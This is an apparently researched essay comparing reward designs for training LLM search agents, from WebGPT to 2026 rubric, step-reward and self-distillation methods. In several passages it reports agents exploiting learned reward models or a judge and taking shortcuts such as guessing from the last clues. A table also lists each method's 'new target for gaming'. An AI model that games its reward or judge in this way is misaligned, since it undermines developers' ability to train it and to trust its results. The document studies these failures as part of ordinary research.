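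DR Tulu's judge also doesn't receive the sources when it grades a criterion. For a separate citation reward, a model splits the report into claims and checks whether the cited passages support each one. Shao and colleagues switched this reward off after 650 steps because it had stopped rising and was slowing training. In a side experiment that ran to step 1,300, agents scored 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. The rubrics produced most of the improvement, but they didn't keep the citations accurate, and the researchers switched the citation reward back on at step 3,350 after citation quality fell.

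The judge does not have to be stronger than the agent. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, was both judge and rubric writer, the average score after 1,000 training steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the two GPT models. This supports the idea that the rubric writer helps mainly because it has more information, such as several attempts to compare, although the Qwen version received only the final answers, not the searches behind them.

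### Evidence for a right answer

Manufactured questions often contain more clues than an agent needs. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives an example whose clues lead from a hospital charity to a city famous for its stone buildings, then to a bus station and finally to a scenic road. The agent has to name the body that took over the road in the early 1970s. An agent trained only on outcome rewards identified the road from the last clues and answered "St. Lawrence Parks Commission". It had considered Ottawa and St. Paul as the city but never settled on either. The answer was correct and earned full reward, although the city was Kingston, Ontario.

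This habit can lead to wrong answers when the last clues are not enough. A BrowseComp question asked for the nationality of a journalist whom a spy had once helped with research for a novel. After 37 rounds, the same agent had not identified the spy. It picked a well-known American journalist who writes spy novels and answered "American", but the journalist in the question was Australian.

In January 2026 Zhang and colleagues introduced citation-aware rubric rewards, which score the evidence behind an answer. Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts and leaves the unknown names blank. The question about the novelist's childhood home would become four statements:

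- Novelist N published all three of her books under her brother's name.
- N grew up in building B.
- Designer D designed B.
- D was born in town T, which is the answer.

The rubric score is the share of statements that pass three checks. The agent's final response must name everyone and everything mentioned in the statement, the cited pages must support the statement, and a chain of other supported statements must connect it to the answer.

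Suppose an agent finds Ada Penrose and cites a page about her books. It also cites a source for Varley's birth in Port Ellery but never names the lighthouse. Its citations support two of the four statements, but nothing connects Penrose to Varley, so only Varley's birth counts and the score is 0.25. Without the connection check, an agent could raise its score by finding any novelist who fits the description.

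The full reward is

outcome × (0.7 + 0.3 × rubric score / highest rubric score in the group)

A wrong answer therefore gets 0, no matter how good its citations are, while a right answer gets at least 0.7. If the best attempt in the group has a rubric score of 1, the attempt above gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 0.775.

Zhang and colleagues trained models of two sizes with a context of 64,000 tokens and tested them with 64,000 and 128,000. These are the average scores, in per cent, on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart, GAIA and a fourth search test:

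| Training | 4 billion, 64,000 | 4 billion, 128,000 | 30 billion, 64,000 | 30 billion, 128,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cold start only | 22.8 | 30.3 | 29.3 | 37.6 |
| Outcome reward | 27.8 | 28.7 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| Outcome and citation rubric | 32.8 | 36.6 | 38.2 | 43.0 |

Adding the rubric to the outcome reward raised scores by roughly 3 to 8 points. The two agents trained on outcome reward alone gained little from a larger context, and with 128,000 tokens both did slightly worse than before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues attribute these weak results to shortcuts. During training, the outcome-only agents made fewer and fewer tool calls, while the agents trained with the rubric eventually made more.

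On a set of BrowseComp questions with about ten statements each, the larger agent still met all three conditions for only 5.2 statements per question after training, compared with 4.0 for the outcome-only agent. The judge seems fairly reliable, since people who reviewed 164 of its decisions about support agreed with 95% of them.

An experiment with the smaller model shows why only correct answers should receive the rubric reward. When the researchers gave it to wrong answers as well, the average score at 128,000 tokens fell from 36.6 to 27.1, below the result for outcome reward alone. If few attempts in a group succeed, a wrong answer with good citations can score above the group's average, and training then reinforces it. Removing only the connection check lowered the score by almost 5 points.

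The method depends on questions that a model can break down in this way, so it cannot be applied directly to requests for reports. Agents trained with it still wrote better reports. The larger agent scored 42.0 on the test of general reports also used to evaluate DR Tulu, compared with 39.3 after outcome-only training.

### Paying each search for what it adds

A citation rubric grades the finished response, so all the searches in an attempt still share one reward. *OASES*, published in April 2026, gives each search its own, based on the trial answers that the model writes before the first search and after each one. The reward for search t is

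r_t = α × (γ_t − γ_(t−1))

where γ_t is the trial answer's token-level F1 after search t and α is a weight, normally 0.5. The final answer earns its own F1 as well.

Suppose the lighthouse question has an answerability of 0.1 before any search, then 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 after the three searches. These figures are invented and are best read as averages over many trial answers. With α set to 1, the first search, which found only tourist pages, gets a reward of 0. The second, which led to Varley's name, gets 0.3, and the third, for his birthplace, gets 0.5. The rewards add up to 0.8, the total rise in answerability. With the usual α of 0.5, each reward would be half as large.

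The sum equals the last score minus the first, because every score in between is added once and subtracted once. An agent therefore cannot earn more reward just by searching more often, or by letting its score fall and then raising it again. DR Tulu's training, by contrast, included a small reward that rose with each of the first three searches, whether or not they found anything.

The weak point is F1, which can reward a guess as if it were progress. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to find the birthday of a film's director, which is April 14, 1955. Its first search finds the director's name but no date. The trial answer changes from "April 20, 1962" to "April 14, 1950", which shares one more word with the correct answer, so the search earns a reward. The new date is still a guess, though the researchers present the reward as credit for finding the director.

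Another example shows the opposite error. The question is where the director of *Legally Blonde* studied, and the answer is the California Institute of the Arts. Before searching, the model guesses the University of Southern California, which scores 0.444 because it shares "of" and "California" with the correct answer. The first search correctly identifies the director, but the model then guesses the University of Melbourne, which shares only "of", so the score drops and a useful search gets a negative reward. Such errors may average out over many questions, but they make the signal noisier than one would expect from the neat sum.

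OASES also trains the model to write good trial answers, which proved essential. One model trained only to search found that the East Sitting Hall in the White House was first used as a reception room and answered correctly. But its trial answer from the same evidence was "2,161,000", a number copied from an example in the prompt.

With Qwen2.5-7B, OASES scored an average F1 of 50.0 on five datasets, 4.1 points above the best rival method. The fairer comparison is with the same system without step rewards or training on trial answers, which OASES beat by about 2 points on three datasets. When the model scored its own progress without being trained to, results on all three were slightly worse than with no step rewards. Using GPT-4o to write the trial answers gave mixed results. The 2-point gain is somewhat uncertain because the full system's score on one dataset differs by 1.6 points between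 two of the paper's tables.

### When every attempt gets the same reward

The citation rubric gives GRPO something to learn from when all the answers in a group are right, since some have better evidence than others. But when all are wrong, every reward is still zero. *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) addresses both cases with criteria for the search itself, such as how the agent words its queries, uses evidence and decides when to stop.

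Their system builds these criteria from groups of attempts with mixed results. A language model compares the best attempt with the worst and with the runner-up, then drafts criteria that might explain the differences. The software keeps a draft only if it separates the attempts and favours those with better answers. Once there are enough drafts, the language model merges recurring ones into general criteria that apply to any question. The software later retires a criterion if it stops separating attempts or no longer correlates with correct answers.

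Two criteria are active at any time. A judge model compares pairs of attempts on each criterion, scoring a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The software averages each attempt's results into a process score, subtracts the group's mean and adds a small multiple of the difference to the ordinary reward. Suppose four attempts all fail, with process scores of 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. Their differences from the mean are +0.25, 0, 0 and −0.25, so training can now favour the first attempt over the last.

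Up to 42% of the groups from which the agent would have learned nothing gained some variation in reward this way. The judge preferred some attempts in those groups to others, but the figure doesn't show whether its preferences were right. The test results are better evidence. With models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, average accuracy on four multi-step datasets was 3.5, 4.2 and 2.0 points higher than with the better of two outcome-only methods. The gains in F1 were smaller, between 1.0 and 2.4 points.

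The process score can have more influence than its small weight suggests. If the optimiser divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, the weight cancels out when every attempt in a group has the same outcome, and the judge's scores alone would determine the update. The first attempt in the example would get an advantage of about +1.4 whether the weight was 0.2 or 0.02, ignoring the fact that the system shrinks negative scores.

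This also seems at odds with Zhang and colleagues' finding that rewarding wrong answers for good evidence made an agent worse. Liu and colleagues reward some wrong attempts, but only using criteria that have been associated with correct answers elsewhere. That filter may explain the different outcome, but the two groups also used different models, questions and tests.

### The model as its own teacher

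*Beyond Outcome Rewards*, from August 2026, describes how to adjust the reward for each step without a reward model or a judge for steps. Before training, a strong language model collects about five short pieces of evidence for each question. When the agent answers wrongly, the software runs the same model on the attempt again, with this evidence and a note that the answer was wrong added to the prompt. The software measures how probable each of the agent's steps would have been with the evidence available, without generating any new text.

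For a typical wrong attempt, each step's penalty is multiplied by

min(P_agent / P_informed, 1 + ε)

where the two probabilities are those of the same step without and with the evidence, and ε limits how far a penalty can grow. In the Search-R1 example with five attempts, every wrong attempt had an advantage of −0.8. Suppose one of them contained a good query with a probability of 20%, and the evidence raises that to 40%. The multiplier is 0.5 and the penalty shrinks to −0.4. If the evidence lowers the probability to 5%, the ratio is 4, but with ε at 0.2 (an invented value) the penalty grows only to −0.96.

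This addresses the problem that Deng and colleagues had linked to GRPO's collapse, in which failed attempts lower the probability of the good searches they contain. However, the multiplier may often be close to all-or-nothing instead of reducing the penalty gradually. A step's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each of 200 tokens is only 2% less likely without the evidence, the ratio is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 0.02, and the penalty nearly vanishes.

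Training the agent to imitate the same model with the evidence in its prompt made tool use collapse and gave worse results than GRPO. With the evidence, the model needed only 3.5 turns per question instead of 17.7, and its accuracy rose from 46% to 82%. An agent that copied this behaviour would learn to stop searching before it had found anything.

When the same information was used as a multiplier, an 8-billion-parameter agent matched or beat GRPO on BrowseComp, GAIA and a third test after half as many training steps. Multiplying cannot help when every attempt in a group earns the same reward, because the advantage is then zero and stays zero.

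### Costs, and what remains of the outcome reward

| Method | Measured gain | Extra work in training | New target for gaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DR Tulu's rubrics | About 11 points over its cold start | Rubric writing, and a judge call for every criterion | The judge's preferences, and errors in the criteria |
| Citation rubric | 3 to 8 points over outcome reward | A rubric per question, and judge calls for every attempt | Pages that state a claim without good grounds |
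| OASES | About 2 points of F1 | About 15% of all generated tokens | Guesses that share words with the key |
| ARBOR | 2 to 4 points of accuracy | Comparisons between pairs of attempts | Searches that merely look careful |
| Self-distillation | Similar results in half the steps | About 5% per step, plus collecting the evidence | Little that is new, as the outcome still sets the direction |

The gains can't be compared across rows, because the researchers used different models and tests. The methods also need very different amounts of computation. OASES and self-distillation add little to a training run, while DR Tulu's training run took 70 days. Each step produced 256 reports, so if each report was scored on ten criteria, 4,000 steps would have needed about 10 million judge calls.

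For questions with a known answer, these methods have supplemented the outcome reward rather than replaced it. The citation rubric gives no reward for a wrong answer, OASES scores its trial answers against the answer key, and ARBOR uses the key to decide which criteria to trust. Self-distillation changes the size of an update but not its direction. Only DR Tulu uses no answer key during reinforcement learning, though its developers used one earlier to filter the short-answer trajectories in its cold start.

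## Why the training signal changed: the explanations tested

Search agents learned from formulas in 2017, from human demonstrations and preferences in 2021, mostly from copied trajectories between 2022 and 2024, and from answer keys in 2025. There are six plausible explanations:

- Pretrained models became good enough to browse without human demonstrations.
- Human labels were too slow and expensive for long runs of reinforcement learning.
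- Policies exploited learned reward models, and answer keys are harder to exploit.
- Researchers switched to questions with short, checkable answers.
- Longer contexts, more computing and better software made it possible to train on long searches.
- Developers became less interested in truthfulness research and more interested in capable products.

Better starting models probably explain why developers stopped recording people browsing. The switch to checkable questions probably explains most of the move from preferences to answer keys, at least in the open projects of 2025. The other four explanations each account for a smaller part of the history.

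### Better starting models

A checkable reward alone does not explain the rise of search agents, because researchers already had one in 2017. Nogueira and Cho could compute a reward for any query, and Buck and colleagues had answers to more than 140,000 quiz clues. But Buck and colleagues started from a translation model that garbled a simple question about the Super Bowl, and reinforcement learning accounted for only about three of the eleven points they gained.

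The 2017 setup had other limits too. The agent never ran a new search, and a later project found that rewriting questions no longer helped when the reader was stronger. The 2017 results therefore show that a checkable reward was not enough, but they do not show that a better starting model was the only thing missing.

Josh Tobin of OpenAI's deep research team blames the starting models. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he recalled how the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared machine learning to a cake, with learning from unlabelled data as the cake itself, supervised learning as the frosting, and reinforcement learning as the cherries on top. Tobin thinks researchers in 2015 and 2016 were "trying to add the cherries before we had the cake".

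John Schulman made a related point in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. He said developers can teach a weak model almost anything with enough data, but a stronger model may do the right thing with no special training. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email for the user. About 30 examples of the model explaining that it couldn't do such things fixed this, even for abilities the examples didn't mention. Admitting a limitation is much easier than browsing, so this doesn't show that 30 examples could have replaced WebGPT's 6,209 demonstrations.

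The history of browsing agents still fits the pattern. Nakano and colleagues collected demonstrations because GPT-3 did not know the browser's commands. Ten months later, PaLM could use a simpler set of commands after seeing six examples. By 2025 Search-R1 needed only a short prompt, with a model less than a twentieth the size of GPT-3. (It also had just one tool to learn.)

Developers still used demonstrations. Tongyi DeepResearch and Iris both began by copying successful trajectories, though these came from other models instead of people. Better starting models make every kind of reward easier to learn from, because more of their attempts succeed, so they cannot explain why developers chose answer keys over preferences.

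### The cost of human labels

Human labelers are too slow to score every attempt in a modern training run. DeepResearcher made 4,096 attempts in each training step. If labelers had compared those answers in pairs, at WebGPT's average of 10 minutes per comparison, each step would have taken about 340 hours of work. All of WebGPT's comparisons took about 3,600 hours, enough time to label ten or eleven of these steps.

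WebGPT's reinforcement learning was slow even though a reward model scored every attempt, so people didn't have to. Each round of PPO took several hours, and Nakano and colleagues stopped training the largest model after 18 rounds.

Labels are expensive partly because of over-optimisation, since developers need new ones as the policy changes. Schulman explained on Talk RL that after some reinforcement learning, the policy has exploited some of the reward model's flaws, and the reward model may score its new answers inaccurately. Developers then collect more comparisons, retrain the reward model and repeat the process. An answer key doesn't need these updates, because a correct answer usually stays correct however the agent found it.

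By 2025 developers could also get preferences without hiring people. DeepSeek had one of its own models choose the better response in each of 66,000 pairs to train R1's helpfulness reward. Cost explains why human labelers became less important, but not why developers preferred answer keys to a model's comparisons.

### Reward models that a policy can exploit

WebGPT and Search-R1 seem to show that answer keys work better than learned rewards. In WebGPT, labelers preferred the answers of a model trained by reinforcement learning on a learned reward to the cloned model's 58% of the time. With an answer key, the larger Search-R1 model gained 12.7 points over the best untrained alternative. The second result looks like a much bigger success, although the two figures measure different things.

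It is less clear that over-optimisation held WebGPT back. Nakano and colleagues listed it as one of several possible reasons why reinforcement learning did worse than best-of-64, and their human evaluations should have caught a serious fall in quality. Over-optimisation may still have limited the gains by forcing them to stop training early.

A reward model can also learn its labelers' biases. Schulman told Talk RL that he worried less about random errors, which a larger dataset can offset, than about consistent preferences, such as favoring long answers. For WebGPT, five people supplied about half of the demonstrations and comparisons. Collecting more comparisons from the same few people would have made the reward model better at predicting their preferences, including their biases.

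Jacob Hilton saw early signs that human judgment was breaking down as a training objective. In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, he expected human judgment to go "pretty far" towards making models more truthful, but thought that people would eventually need help from AI to judge answers, possibly through model-written critiques or debate. His target was for 99.9% of a model's unhedged claims in ordinary use to be free of negligent falsehoods. He thought developers could reach it with better pretrained models, WebGPT's methods, some form of debate, and training on questions designed to make the model fail. He proposed strengthening human judgment, so its weakness did not have to lead developers to answer keys.

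Answer keys do not guarantee good training either. Search-R1's GRPO runs collapsed even though exact-match scoring gives no credit for persuasive wrong answers, and Zhang and colleagues found that agents trained on outcomes learned to guess from the last few clues. DR Tulu showed that by late 2025, developers could run reinforcement learning for thousands of steps with a judge model and no answer key, although one version still seemed to exploit the judge.

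### Questions chosen for their answers

The best-known argument for checkable tasks is AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, and Wei's examples include BrowseComp's questions. But checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it.

Wei's "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks this down into five conditions, which the table applies to three of the signals used to train search agents:

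| Condition | Labelers' preferences | WebGPT's reward model | Answer key with exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People agree on what is good | Two labelers agreed 73% of the time | Learns from the same labels | Usually, for a short fact |
| Checking takes seconds | No, about 10 minutes per pair | Yes | Yes |
| Many answers can be checked at once | Only with many labelers | Yes | Yes |
| The score closely tracks quality | Partly, because of shared biases | Less so as the policy changes | Partly, because of lucky guesses and faulty keys |
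| The score ranks answers finely | Yes, with enough comparisons | Yes | No, only right or wrong |

The reward model is as fast as an answer key and ranks answers more finely. By Wei's conditions, an answer key's main advantages are therefore agreement on what counts as a good answer and, when the key is correct, accuracy.

Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing something in advance, such as an answer key or a set of tests for a computer program. The developers of Iris and similar agents did this by building questions around known answers. Someone or something still has to establish the right answer to each question, but only once, and the same key can then be used to grade 16 attempts in one training step and many more later.

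Wei argues for the "law" but does not measure the relationship. His evidence is that most popular AI benchmarks have been easy to check and AI has so far solved them. But he also says benchmarks without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. If so, researchers would rarely notice when AI learned a task that is hard to check, and the law would look stronger than it is.

His answer to the lack of fine ranking, averaging right-or-wrong scores over many questions, is also incomplete for training. It can rank two models, but GRPO has to rank several attempts at the same question. If all of them are wrong, results on other questions don't help rank them. The step rewards and citation rubrics of 2026 partly address this.

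The WebGPT team had moved on from trivia to long answers, but about 10% of the questions in its reinforcement learning still came from TriviaQA, which has an answer key. The team could have checked answers to these questions against the key, but it used the reward model's predictions of human preferences for them too.

In 2025, Search-R1 and ReSearch went back to question-answering datasets that already had answer keys. This made training much easier but gave their agents a narrower task than WebGPT's. Search-R1 did poorly when DR Tulu tested it on long answers, so its method was not a better way to do what WebGPT did.

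The choice of questions therefore best explains why the open projects switched to answer keys. It explains OpenAI's approach less well, because the company trained deep research both on questions with known answers and on open-ended tasks with rubrics.

### Longer searches came later

Longer contexts and better software cannot explain why Search-R1 used an answer key, because its searches were shorter than WebGPT's. Search-R1 could take up to four actions per question, including the answer, while WebGPT could take up to 100 browsing actions. WebGPT didn't need a long context for this because it started each step with a new one.

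The amount of training did grow later. In each round of WebGPT's PPO training, Nakano and colleagues ran 256 copies of the browser in parallel, and the model took 256 actions in each. Over 18 rounds this comes to about 1.2 million actions, counting the extra answers the model wrote from the same references. No action was longer than 64 tokens, because the software split long answers into several actions. A training run for DR Tulu 2 includes roughly 10 million searches. Its model is less than a fortieth the size of WebGPT's, so each search takes far less compute to generate.

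Computing and software therefore help explain how agents went from a handful of searches to hundreds, and why researchers outside the largest companies could train them. They also made reinforcement learning more practical with any reward, including DR Tulu's rubrics.

Developers may also have neglected long tasks. In his 2024 interview with Patel, a few months before OpenAI announced o1, Schulman said that most training data still covered single steps. He expected training on longer projects to make models much better, whether developers supervised only the final output or every step. He thought many easy gains remained because the area was so new.

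### From truthfulness to products

Hilton's account supports the idea that WebGPT's aims shaped its training. In *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, he told the science writer Chris Patrick that "most of the benefit of WebGPT is practice" for aligning more capable models. He explained that people can't give useful feedback if they can't tell whether an answer is true. A team that wanted to study this problem needed human judges, even where an answer key was available.

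Hilton spent the first half of 2022 on a version of WebGPT that could hold a conversation, and he handed it over to Schulman when he left OpenAI. It eventually became ChatGPT. Schulman told Patel that conversation was the natural next step because people want to ask follow-up questions, and the model sometimes needs to ask one too. The chat version could browse at first, but the team gave this less emphasis because the model had already learned so much in training. Another reason reinforcement learning on browsing became rare after WebGPT is therefore that OpenAI had found a more useful application for the same methods.

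But an interest in products is no special reason to use answer keys. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on human preferences, a natural choice for a product that people have to like. Search-R1, which relied entirely on an answer key, was a research project. The change in aims explains why OpenAI stopped treating truthfulness as the main purpose of a browsing agent, but not which reward it chose next.

The change also gave citations a different purpose. Labelers used WebGPT's citations to help judge its answers, and those judgments helped train it. Search-R1 did not need citations, since a formula can compare "Port Ellery" with the answer key without using a source. OpenAI's deep research team brought them back for users. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Fulford said that citations let people see where the model gets its information.

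### Is human judgment a ceiling?

A broader argument against training on human preferences appeared in April 2025, a month after Search-R1. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI is about to learn mainly from its own interactions with the world instead of from human data. They call a human preference a "prejudgement" because the person rates an action without seeing its consequences, like someone who approves a cake recipe without tasting the cake. An agent trained this way cannot discover a better strategy if its raters fail to recognise that the strategy is better.

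"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes "grounded" rewards, which come from the effects of an agent's actions. A language tutor could learn from its students' exam results, and a cooking assistant could learn from what people say after eating a cake it helped make.

The history of AI that Silver and Sutton describe resembles the history of search agents. Reinforcement learning first succeeded in games and other simulations with clear rewards. Researchers then turned to models trained on human data, which could do many more things but were less able to discover new strategies. Silver and Sutton expect the next agents to combine both strengths. Tobin describes much the same sequence in his cake analogy.

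WebGPT's results suggest that relying on human judgment limits a model less than it may seem. Labelers preferred its best answers to those of its human demonstrators 56% of the time, so they could recognise answers better than the ones people had written. They also judged the answer and its quotes without seeing the searches, so an unusual search strategy could earn a high reward as long as it led to an answer they liked. The limit matters more for answers that people wrongly dislike, such as a correct one that contradicts a common belief.

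Training with answer keys has some of the same problem. Silver and Sutton place training on experts' answers in the "era of human data" and warn that it can pass on the experts' mistakes. An agent trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might attribute a physical event to spirits. But they also praise DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, in which R1-Zero learned mathematics by matching known answers.

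The Iris agent correctly answered "Bolton" to the question about *Game of Thrones*, but it was marked wrong because the person who wrote the answer key had made a mistake. The reward still depended on human judgment, made before the agent began its search. The change from preferences to answer keys was therefore only a partial move towards the grounded rewards that Silver and Sutton have in mind.

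They suggest that a neural network could choose and combine grounded signals to suit each user's goal, with occasional feedback from the user to correct it. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a reply on a personal blog, objects that they do not explain how this would work. Somebody still has to decide which observations count as rewards and what to do when two conflict. Suppose a user gives a report on rent control a high rating but later finds a serious error in it. A network that learned to weigh the rating against the error would be another learned reward, and the agent might learn to exploit it.

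### Experiments that change one thing

Comparing WebGPT with Search-R1 cannot settle which explanation matters most, because the two projects differ in their models, search tools, questions, training methods and rewards. Comparisons within a single project are more useful.

The best of these explanations concern the starting model. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning for mathematics failed with small models but succeeded with larger ones. Jin and colleagues compared search agents of the same size, and the one that started from an ordinary base model did much better than the one that started from a model that had already learned to reason but had trouble with the search format. Being able to use the search tool from the start mattered more than extra training in reasoning.

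Wan and colleagues changed only how they compared answers with the known correct ones, and a judge model worked better than F1. Using a model as a judge is therefore not a problem in itself, at least when the judge has a known answer to refer to.

DeepSeek trained R1 with both kinds of reward but used the learned one only briefly, for fear of reward hacking. This supports the over-optimisation explanation, but DeepSeek used the two rewards to train different skills, so the comparison isn't direct.

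A direct test would give two copies of the same model the same browser and the same questions with known answers. One copy would learn from the answer key and the other from a reward model trained on people's preferences. WebGPT's trivia questions would have suited this test, but neither the WebGPT paper nor *Search-R1* includes it. If the second copy's accuracy rose and then fell while its reward kept rising, over-optimisation would be a good explanation for the switch to answer keys. If both copies improved equally, better starting models and easier questions would explain more of Search-R1's success.
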